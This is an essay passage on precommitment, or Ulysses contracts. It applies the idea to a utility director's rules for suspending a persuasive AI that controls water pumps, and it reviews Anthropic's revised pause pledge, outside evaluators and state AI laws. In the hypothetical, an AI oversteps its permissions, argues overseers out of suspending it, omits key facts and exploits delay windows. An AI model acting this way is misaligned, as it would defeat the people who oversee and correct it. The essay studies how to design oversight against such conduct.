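The legal scholar Stephen Holmes gave the best-known defence of constitutional precommitment in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988). Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine had argued that no generation may bind the next. Holmes answered that inherited rules can let people do more, much as grammar lets them say things they otherwise couldn't. A generation that inherits working elections can make other decisions without first fighting over how to hold elections. Some restrictions also protect the freedom to change course. Rules that prevent a majority from silencing its critics or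 cancelling the next election keep it from stopping a later majority that wants to correct its mistakes. The director's contract meets this standard fairly well, since later managers can always put a suspended AI back in service.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that this kind of argument treats later disagreement as if it were a loss of reason. He imagines Bridget, who after long religious doubt settles on faith in a personal God. She locks away the theology books that fed her doubts and gives a friend the keys, with orders never to return them. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the keys. She isn't drunk or ill, and a friend who refuses her is taking one side in an argument she is still having with herself. Waldron thinks constitutional rights are similar. Citizens disagreed about them in good faith when they adopted the constitution,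 and still do, so entrenching one answer silences people who later reach another. Entrenchment doesn't end the disagreement either, because judges have to interpret the constitution and settle their own disagreements by voting.

Suppose the utility's board adopts the director's contract by five votes to four, and one member changes her mind in June. The AI may have persuaded her, or she may have read the audits more carefully. Either way, four of the five members now in the majority held the same view in April, before the AI had argued about any suspension. The board can reasonably use the contract to decide in advance who turns the switch after a finding, but it has much less justification for using the contract to fix permanently how much risk the city should accept.

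British constitutional law is in line with Waldron's view. Under the traditional rule, a parliament cannot bind its successors, so a later one can repeal any Act by an ordinary majority. Parliament could therefore override the precommitment in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which generally required two-thirds of MPs to vote for an early election. In October 2019 the government lost such a vote, and the next day the House of Commons passed, by simple majority, a short bill setting an election date. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

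A company's board can usually reverse its own policies, as a sovereign parliament can reverse its own laws. But unlike the parliament, a company has courts, regulators and business partners outside it that could enforce a commitment, and it can choose whether to give them that power.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The fullest AI example is a pledge by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety measures. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered its model at the time, Claude 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded at half of a set of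 tasks that tested for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own.

Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months. It designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the investigation confirmed the danger, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

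This was a better contract than the director's first clause. It had a trigger, an instruction and a margin for error, and Anthropic had considered whether it could carry out the instruction. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, decided whether a warning had been too cautious, and could rewrite the policy. Any rewrite needed approval from its board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first but did not need its consent. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

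The text also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in one kind of emergency, when a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would first consult governments and would make its case in public as far as possible. A footnote on measuring risk ruled out using the danger from other companies' language models as an excuse for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

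*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the policy's second version widened that exception in October 2024. It let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also replaced its fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, and doubled the three-month interval to six. The main promise survived these changes. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

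Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed it. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards in the first group and moved the more demanding ones for future models to the second, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, but only while the lead lasts. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, but has not yet matched them itself.

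Competition and argument among people, not persuasion by an AI, led Anthropic to change its pledge. The case is therefore not evidence about AI persuasion, but it does test whether a pledge holds when its author can amend it.

### The reasons and the replies

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable states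 as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument in the policy itself was about competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, went further and argued that the specific commitments had been a mistake, because the people writing them could not know enough about future models to choose them well. He thought that ambitious but achievable goals would do more good, and that the pledge distorted the company's judgement. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force a very costly pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before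 the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

This is a strong argument against the way Anthropic built the trigger, but a weaker one against having a trigger at all. The director's auditors can sign a finding without losing anything if the AI is switched off, whereas Anthropic had to report on itself and bear the consequences of what it reported.

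Some early evidence supports Karnofsky's alternative. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards that the company met in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Mowshowitz grants that the company had technically kept the right to change the policy, and he thinks it is better to admit that a promise will not hold than to break it quietly later. But Karnofsky had complained that people treated revisions as dishonourable, and Mowshowitz argues that this reaction was how the promise was enforced,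 because only the fear of angering people deterred the company from breaking it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to agree with much of it. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the pledge and pause, which Anthropic believed would have lost it its place in the field. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added openness, and that a company admitting unacceptable risk in a report would cause far less alarm than a pause.

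### Failure or justified revision?

The pledge failed as a precommitment. It left Anthropic with every option it had before, only making some of them more embarrassing to take, and the company took the one that the pledge was supposed to remove. Whether dropping the pledge was wise is a separate question. Habryka thinks, without contradiction, that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word.

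The reasons also differ in kind. Anthropic learned from experience that its tests gave unclear results, and a sensible contract should allow for discoveries like that. But everyone involved in 2023 already knew that competitors were building similar models, and a safety pledge is most valuable when keeping it means falling behind. If pausing alone would do more harm than good, that was a reason not to make the pledge.

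The original text did little to help readers tell a failure from a justified revision, because it gave Anthropic two ways out of the pledge. Outsiders could examine the conditions for the emergency exception. The general power to amend, which Anthropic used, required only a board vote, a consultation and publication. Suppose the company had instead written in 2023 that it would drop the pledge only if a pause had begun and an outside body confirmed that rivals were pressing ahead without equivalent safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, those conditions had not been met by February 2026, so the same decision would clearly have been a breach. If another clause had let the company replace any test that outside experts judged uninformative, its rewrite of the biology thresholds would have been a legitimate use of the contract.

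One could fairly reply that announcing the change early was more honest than waiting until the pledge came due. But Anthropic could have kept that advantage with a notice period, by announcing in February that the pledge would end in, say, a year and remaining bound by it until then.

Anthropic has since held back a model although no pledge required it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend in January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Reports differ on whether the company is pausing general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) or delaying training (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

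Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks is short, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. A longer and more expensive delay would be better evidence of the company's good intentions, but it wouldn't show that the company had bound itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. So far Anthropic has shown only that it is willing.

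### Evaluators and state laws

One partial remedy is to let outsiders see what the company is doing and publish what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

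The company keeps some control over the details. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement is useful, and it addresses the weakness Karnofsky identified, since METR would not bear the losses from a pause.

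But METR has no switch, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the access began, that it is not a meaningful check because it has no authority over the company that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also notes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has done a little to address the first complaint. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. However, the board need only consult the trust before amending those rules.

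State laws come closer to an enforceable commitment because a company cannot amend them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it.

| | What a developer can pay for | Maximum penalty | May it rewrite its own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
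| Outside evaluators | Nothing, though a bad report may embarrass it | None | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish a framework, breaking it, making misleading statements about it, or not reporting a serious incident within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same failures, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million at first, then $3 million | Yes, on similar terms |

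Neither state requires a company to promise a pause. A company that promises one in its legal framework risks a fine if it quietly breaks the promise, but it can openly withdraw it. California's law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and did not prevent it from doing so. The fines are also small. The laws count a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue, and a pause could cost far more.

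A company can also choose which of its promises to make legally enforceable. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It may therefore have no legal duty to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, although it might still violate California's ban on misleading statements if it falsely claimed to be keeping that promise.

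### Who may change the utility's contract

The director first asks the board to adopt her contract, so that it applies to whoever holds her job. This makes the board the contract's author, able to amend it as freely as Anthropic's board did. An AI that could not get past the supervisor's card might then try to persuade nine board members instead, or wait for a budget crisis to lead them to amend the contract.

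She wants to stop the board from rewriting the contract in the week it comes due, but she doesn't want to forbid changes, because Waldron is right that a later board may have good reasons for them. So she proposes that any change that weakens the contract should take effect after 60 days, and that the old text should cover every finding until then. Changes that strengthen it can apply at once. If a clause turns out to be badly wrong, the utility may have to accept one or two needless suspensions during the 60 days, at up to £1 million each.

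The board could abolish a 60-day rule as easily as it adopted one, just as Parliament got round its own two-thirds rule. The rule therefore has to be somewhere the board cannot change it alone, such as the licence the utility needs from a regulator to supply water. The utility should give the regulator its reasons for a change on paper and not publish them, because the AI could read anything published. The regulator may be slow or timid, but it can refuse to change the licence even if the whole board has come to agree with the AI.

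She adds a seventh clause:

> The board has adopted this commitment, and it applies to whoever is director. A change that makes suspension quicker or more likely applies at once. A change that makes suspension slower or less likely applies 60 days after the board sends it to the regulator with its reasons and the outside engineer's written opinion. Until then, the old text covers every finding. The regulator has written these rules about changes into the utility's licence, so the board cannot alter them alone.

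## Whether the earlier decision may overrule the later one, and how to write the release terms

With seven clauses in place, the director's contract would probably hold. In June the supervisor would turn the switch even as she objected by telephone. But she would be sober, competent and in charge of the utility, and she might be right. He could tell her only that she agreed to this in April, and it isn't obvious why the April decision should overrule the June one. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this for decades, mostly in cases about patients.

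### The case for the earlier decision

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect a decision that looks bad for the person making it because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, because they also have a right to do what they themselves think is bad for them, as many smokers do.

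If people have a right to shape their whole lives, they can decide how others should treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. It gives a document signed years earlier more weight than it would have as evidence of what would be good for the person, since a healthy person is a poor judge of what they would want after developing dementia. Dworkin accepts that precedent autonomy can require doctors to let a patient with dementia die while the patient pleads to live, although he allows that there may be other good reasons to treat the patient.

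Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. After an accident, the man needs blood and pleads for it. If the accident has also deranged him, Dworkin would withhold the transfusion, because the man can no longer cancel his decision. If his mind is clear and he simply finds that he wants to live, Dworkin would give it to him, because he changed his mind while he was still in charge of his life. Dworkin would do so even if everyone were confident that the man would be appalled tomorrow.

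The director in June is still in charge of hers, so Dworkin's argument for honouring earlier decisions would let her cancel this one.

Standing and Lawlor (2019) argue in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that doctors should sometimes enforce a contract even on a patient who can still make decisions. They mean patients who, like P, the former electrician with bipolar disorder, are "spiralling", or showing the early signs of another relapse.

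Standing and Lawlor offer four arguments and want readers to weigh them together:

- Competence comes in degrees, and a spiralling patient may have less of it than when they signed, even if they still pass the test.
- The contract may protect what the patient cares about most.
- A doctor who does nothing for a vulnerable patient who asked for help in advance may be guilty of neglect.
- The contract overrules the patient only for a while. Ulysses's crew could tell him that he is free to sail back to the Sirens later, once he can no longer hear them.

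They also suggest how to recognise a genuine change of mind. If a patient called Jack makes an appointment to cancel his contract and explains why, his doctors should probably believe him. If he says he has changed his mind only after the police have picked him up and a friend has reported that he stopped taking his medication, the doctors should be more suspicious.

Little of this helps the director's supervisor, because the director is as competent in June as she was in April, and she knows more. Jack's appointment is a good test because spiralling makes people impulsive, but a director whom the AI had persuaded would readily make an appointment, bring figures and argue well. The argument about time still applies, since overruling her for two days is much easier to justify than overruling her permanently.

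### The case for the later decision

A medical student described Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin later asked readers to imagine that she had refused in advance all but palliative care for any other illness (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin held that respecting her autonomy means following that instruction. Some of his critics focus on the person who has to live with the old decision.

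The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that if a patient can still enjoy and take part in life, doctors should sometimes disregard an earlier instruction that would hasten death. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she bases such limits on following earlier instructions on the shortcomings of deciding in advance and the duty to protect people now living with a disability.

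The patients in the hospital would also have to live with the director's April decision. In April she didn't know that their water pressure might depend on one valve during a heatwave. If following the contract would seriously harm them, that is a reason to make an exception, however wise it seemed when she wrote it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill objects, on grounds of freedom itself, to enforcing a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Society normally leaves people's voluntary choices alone, partly because their choosing something is evidence that they find it desirable, or at least bearable. A slave's staying is no such evidence, because he cannot leave. By selling himself, he also gives up all later use of the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choice. Mill concludes, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He thinks this reasoning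 applies far beyond slavery, though practical needs limit it.

Mill would let a passer-by seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because nobody wants to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill would allow only a warning, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. The director is calm and has been warning herself since April, so by this rule the supervisor should let her go ahead.

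But Mill's rule is for people who risk only themselves, and the director's decision would put a whole city at risk. The utility gave her authority over the pumps to use on other people's behalf, and it can attach conditions. Overruling her therefore wrongs her less than forced treatment would wrong a competent patient, whose right to refuse an injection is a private liberty. If the contract turns out badly, the residents have a stronger complaint than she does, because they never signed it. Mill notes that the law does not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties.

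### Which self to side with

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) asks how an outsider should choose between a person's earlier and later wishes. His main example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith approaches with a hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab understands exactly what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but he begs them not to burn him. They do it anyway, and he never seems to resent it.

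Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he began to doubt that his thanks would prove anything, because it is easy to choose the hot iron when nobody is about to use it. He makes the same point about a person who refuses to get out of bed. Everyone who writes about the problem is awake, so no one speaks for the self that would rather sleep.

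The director wrote her contract in April, when no heatwave was on the way and she had no hospital to worry about. This gave her some distance from the AI's arguments, but also from the people a suspension might hurt, so she shouldn't assume she was impartial.

Schelling describes American law as mostly putting a person's present wishes ahead of his earlier ones. A person cannot pay a health farm to keep him there after he asks to leave, or write a will that he can't change. "Dr. Jekyll can ask to be locked up for his own good," Schelling writes, but when Mr. Hyde asks to leave, his keepers have to let him out. A promise needs a recipient, and a person who makes one to himself can always release himself. Schelling sees a gap in the law, which lets people bind themselves to others but rarely for their own good.

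He is still unsure whether the law should fill it. Mr Hyde might get to the lawyer first and bind Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Employers and judges might demand "voluntary" commitments from people in no position to refuse. He also doubts that a person always has one authentic self. If a patient begs to die every night and is glad to be alive every noon, both wishes may be genuine, and the problem is how to be fair to both.

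The director's April and June decisions are easier to reconcile than the patient's conflicting wishes, because in both months she wants clean water at a decent pressure from a system that people can control. She disagrees with herself about the facts, and an engineer can check facts such as whether a valve was sticking. The patient's conflict is about whether his nights should count for more than his days, which a doctor cannot discover.

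### Looking forward, looking back

Davis (2008), in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent*, looks for a justification that does not depend on past wishes. In his view, doctors respect a patient's autonomy by helping the patient shape their circumstances over time, since the patient will live with the results. Overruling a competent patient's refusal today can serve that aim if it protects the life the patient is trying to build.

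This supports a contract that only stops the AI, because that leaves the director more choices afterwards. But Davis writes about episodes of illness, which pass. The director may never return to her April opinion, and she shouldn't if the AI was right.

Other writers consider what the person thinks afterwards. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case of J.S., a psychiatric patient who consented to an experimental medication and later, while ill, refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his usual medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

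The philosopher Oliver Hallich would give J.S.'s later reaction a lot of weight. In a 2024 paper with the same title as Elster's, *Ulysses Revisited*, he argues that a Ulysses contract authorises doctors to treat a patient and protects them from blame, but that whether the treatment was right depends on whether the patient consents in retrospect. So doctors can be justified and still turn out to have done wrong. For this reason, he thinks these contracts should not be binding.

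The director's contract already protects the supervisor from blame. But if it only authorised him to suspend the AI, rather than required him to, she could ask him not to, and he would have no reason to refuse. Her approval afterwards is also a poor test if the AI can still persuade her. An AI that had talked her out of suspending it could spend the summer convincing her that she had decided well.

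Widdershoven and Berghmans (2001) see the contract as part of a continuing story in which patient and doctor try to make sense of recurring crises and get some control over them. If so, they can revise the contract as they learn what each crisis was like, without permanently settling which self has authority. The director already meets the outside engineer twice a year, and they should also meet after every suspension to compare what she believed that evening with what others found out. The weakness in her case is that the AI also helps to write the story, through the reports she reads every day. They should check the AI's account along with the other documents, and discuss them without the AI present.

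### Corrupted, convinced or misled

People often bind themselves because they fear they will become worse. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. Then he makes her promise never to agree, whatever he says later, and asks her to think of him as no longer the same man if he loses those ideals. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

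Parfit compares this with a smoker whose friend has promised never to give him cigarettes. Begging does not release the friend, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, as extreme stress does and as the Sirens clouded Odysseus's. But most people think that someone whose judgement is clear can always release others from promises they made to him. So the wife has grounds to refuse if she believes either that her husband can no longer judge clearly, or that the young man she promised has, in a sense, ceased to exist and nobody else can release her.

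Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the idea of a new self undermines the arrangement. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man had no right to give away his inheritance, because nobody can bind another person with his own promise. After twenty years the wife is probably a new self too, so she is free of her promise and may even count as a widow. The director can't rely on the idea of a new self either. She is only two months older in June, and if she really were someone else by then, the contract would be one person overruling another.

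In a later version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man speaks of his "corrupted later self". He would say this of any later self who wanted the document revoked. The description fits a husband who has grown used to comfort and no longer cares about the peasants. It doesn't fit one who still cares about them, but has watched peasants on a neighbouring estate lose their new land to moneylenders and now wants to put his own land in a trust for them. He has become convinced that his old plan would hurt the people it was meant to help, and if his wife refuses to revoke the document, she protects the plan at the peasants' expense.

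*Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) proposes that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only if her earlier decision expresses the values she still holds at the time of the later decision, and does so better than the later decision does. By that standard, the document arguably binds neither husband. The comfortable one no longer holds the values behind it, and the other has found a better way to serve them. The principle does support binding someone who keeps her values but is about to act against them because she is weak or has been misled.

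The director faces this risk. She is unlikely to stop caring about the city's water in an hour, but she may reason well from the same values and still reach the wrong conclusion because the AI chose her facts. Parfit's distinction between clouded and unclouded judgement doesn't cover this case. Mill comes closer when he discusses gambling houses. He sees considerable force in the argument that people, even those of sound mind, should choose "as free as possible from the arts of persons" who profit from the outcome.

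The April decision serves her values better if the AI has misled her, but the June decision does if its argument is sound, and in that case the contract has no authority over her under Franklin-Hall's principle. Nobody can tell that evening which is true, and her own certainty is little help. The contract can therefore have authority over her for as long as other people need to find out. After that, if the argument has survived their checks, holding her to the April decision would protect the plan at the expense of the values it was meant to serve, as the wife would by refusing the husband with the trust.

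### When binding undermines autonomy

These arguments suggest six questions to ask of any such contract. Mill's slavery contract does as badly as possible on most of them, and the Russian's document falls between the best and the worst.

| Question | Selling oneself into slavery | The Russian's document | The director's contract so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | For life | For life, unless his wife agrees to revoke it | At least two days per suspension, with no upper limit |
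| How much does it cover? | Everything he does | His land | One order about one system |
| Can its effects be undone? | No | Hardly, once the peasants own the land | Mostly, by putting the AI back in service |
| Is there a way out? | None | His wife's consent | Yes, once the checks are finished, or in 60 days for the contract itself |
| Did the author foresee this kind of case? | He can't foresee a lifetime | He foresaw losing his ideals but not learning that the plan was bad | She foresaw persuasion but not a mistaken finding |
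| Does it bind others? | Not necessarily | His wife | Later directors, the operators and, in effect, the residents |

A contract can be acceptable despite a bad answer to one question if the other answers are good. For example, a person might reasonably accept an irreversible operation that they had thought about for years. The questions also affect one another, because the harder a contract is to get out of, the more its writer must have foreseen, and nobody foresees everything. Dworkin himself recognises precedent autonomy only where someone actually made a decision with the present circumstances in mind, not where the decision would merely have been in character.

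The contract does well on the two things that matter most for the director: how much it covers and whether its effects can be undone. She keeps control of everything else the utility does. Later directors will have to accept the contract to get the job, which is the kind of pressure Schelling worried about, but it binds them only in their work and they can decline the post. The contract is harder to justify to the residents, who can't opt out of low water pressure and are protected only by the reservoir exception and a limit on how long a suspension can last.

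The table also shows two faults in the contract's release terms. If the checks never finish, perhaps because an engineer is ill or the AI has made a claim that is very slow to test, the auditors can keep the key forever. And if they sign a finding by mistake, nobody has the power to cancel the suspension.

### Five ways out

Release terms have to free a director who is right to abandon the commitment but hold one whom the AI has fooled, and no single rule does both well.

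| Release term | What a persuasive AI could still achieve | What a director who is right would lose |
|---|---|---|
| She can revoke at any time | Everything, by convincing her once | Nothing |
| She can revoke after a delay | The same, if she is still convinced when the delay ends | The length of the delay |
| An outsider reads the AI's case and decides | Release, if the case also convinces the outsider | Reading time, and every sound case the outsider rejects |
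| The commitment expires on a fixed date | Release without convincing anyone, by waiting | Everything until that date |
| Only facts named in advance end it | Nothing by argument, though it might fake the facts | Every good reason that nobody thought of |

A contract that the director can revoke at any time is no better than no contract. With the figures used for the waiting period, it costs £2.83 million on average, compared with £0.3 million for a contract that always holds.

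The law usually protects people from rash decisions by making them wait. Schelling observes that this works against a self that takes control long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the wait. A director who has heard good arguments may well still be convinced when the wait ends. A two-day wait protects her because people use the time to check what the AI told her.

An outside reader may be a better safeguard, because in a written argument the AI can't answer the reader's doubts as they arise, and the reader can stop to look things up. But Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were also reading text, and a slowed-down AI still persuaded them about as well as the best human debaters did.

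Suppose the reader can cancel a suspension before it starts, and accepts nine in ten of the sound cases that convinced the director. If he stops half of the bad ones, the average cost is £1.46 million, using the same figures as for the waiting period. A contract that always holds costs £0.3 million on average. A reader is better than no release only if he stops more than about 91 percent of the bad arguments that have already convinced a competent director. He is unlikely to manage that by reading alone, but has a better chance if he can ring the hospital and inspect the valve.

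Automatic expiry keeps a forgotten contract from staying in force indefinitely, but its effect depends on what expires. If the suspension expired, the AI would return by default, which the fifth clause rules out. Letting the auditors' hold on the key expire is safer, because the decision then returns to the director. The same reasoning counts against an expiry date for the whole contract, since an AI could behave well until then.

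Release terms that depend on facts named in advance leave the AI the least to argue about, but they can leave out good reasons for release. In another of Schelling's examples, a smoker has arranged to pay a forfeit whenever anyone catches him smoking. He may learn that he is dying anyway, that somebody has developed harmless tobacco, or that tobacco does not hurt him. Any of these would be a good reason to cancel the arrangement, but the terms would release him only if he had thought of it beforehand. Schelling asks how anyone could design a way out of a commitment meant to have none.

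He himself suggests inspection. If someone has agreed to stay in a cell until he has gone thirty days without smoking, and he starts screaming, somebody has to find out why. If he only wants a cigarette, they can leave him there. Standing and Lawlor likewise discuss Dresser's idea of an override clause, in which patients state the circumstances that should cancel their directive, such as needing more physical restraint than they would accept. The director's reservoir gauge already shows whether the city is in trouble, so nobody has to judge how convincing she sounds.

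She sets different terms for different decisions. Before a suspension starts, only the auditors can stop it, by withdrawing their finding. Both must sign the withdrawal and name the record they misread, so a general feeling that they were too harsh isn't enough. Once the AI is off, the terms become easier over time because the suspension gets harder to sustain. After two days she can bring the AI back if the checks are finished, and after seven days she can do so even if they aren't, because the operators can manage with borrowed help for one week but not two.

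She keeps the 60-day delay for ending the contract itself. A patient AI could exploit this by persuading the board in spring and exceeding its permissions in late summer. The delay gives the outside engineer and the regulator time to object, but if they don't, the contract ends. She accepts this because a commitment that no later board could end would start to resemble the one Mill rejected.

### The finished commitment

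The seven clauses have grown too long for a supervisor to read at night with the director shouting down the telephone. She turns them into an annex and puts one page in front:

> If two outside auditors sign a finding that the AI sent a pump, valve or alarm a command outside its written permissions, the supervisor on duty will suspend it, even if I object. Only the auditors can cancel the suspension, by withdrawing their finding in writing and naming the record they misread. Otherwise, the AI will stay off until I return it to service. I may do so after at least two days, once other people have finished checking its written case, or after seven days even if they have not. During the suspension, if a reservoir falls below its mark and nobody can refill it by hand, the AI may run its pumps with an operator approving each command. Nothing here requires anyone to keep the AI running. The board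 may weaken or end this commitment with 60 days' notice to the regulator, but this text will still govern earlier findings. Where the seven attached clauses differ from this page, this page takes precedence.

Now suppose that the auditors deliver their finding on a Monday evening in June, with the heatwave due on Wednesday.

If the AI is right, the contract makes things worse. The director rings to object, the supervisor reads her the card, and the operators take over. By Wednesday afternoon an engineer has found that the valve does stick, the hospital has confirmed that its pressure was falling that weekend, and the equipment's logs match the AI's account. The director puts the AI back in service that evening. By then the city has spent the first day of the heatwave on manual control, with low pressure in some districts and a bill of up to £1 million. The director was right on Monday, but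 the contract stopped her from acting. She can now trust the AI's account because other people have checked it, and at the next review she can ask for the valve to be added to the AI's list of permissions.

If the AI is wrong, she is just as sure on Monday evening and argues just as well. But on Tuesday the engineer finds that the valve moves freely, and the hospital's records show normal pressure all weekend. She leaves the AI off and asks the auditors to find out what it was doing. The contract can't force her to conclude that the AI was wrong. If she decides that the engineer is mistaken, she can bring the AI back on Wednesday evening, and the £10 million loss may follow. A cleverer AI would have sent three true claims and left out the one fact that mattered, and the checks would have supported it. The other people's written questions are her main protection against that, but they may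 not think of the right one.

The third possibility is that the trigger was a false alarm because the auditors confused two valves with similar numbers, and the one the AI moved was on its list. Even if the operators suspect this on Monday night, nobody in the control room may act on it, because a persuasive AI would also offer a plausible story about a clerical error. On Tuesday morning an operator shows the auditors the equipment log. They sign a withdrawal that names the entry they misread and release the key, and the director has the AI running again by lunchtime. If the auditors are too proud to admit the mistake, she can still restart the AI on Wednesday evening if the checks are finished, or the following Monday if they are not.
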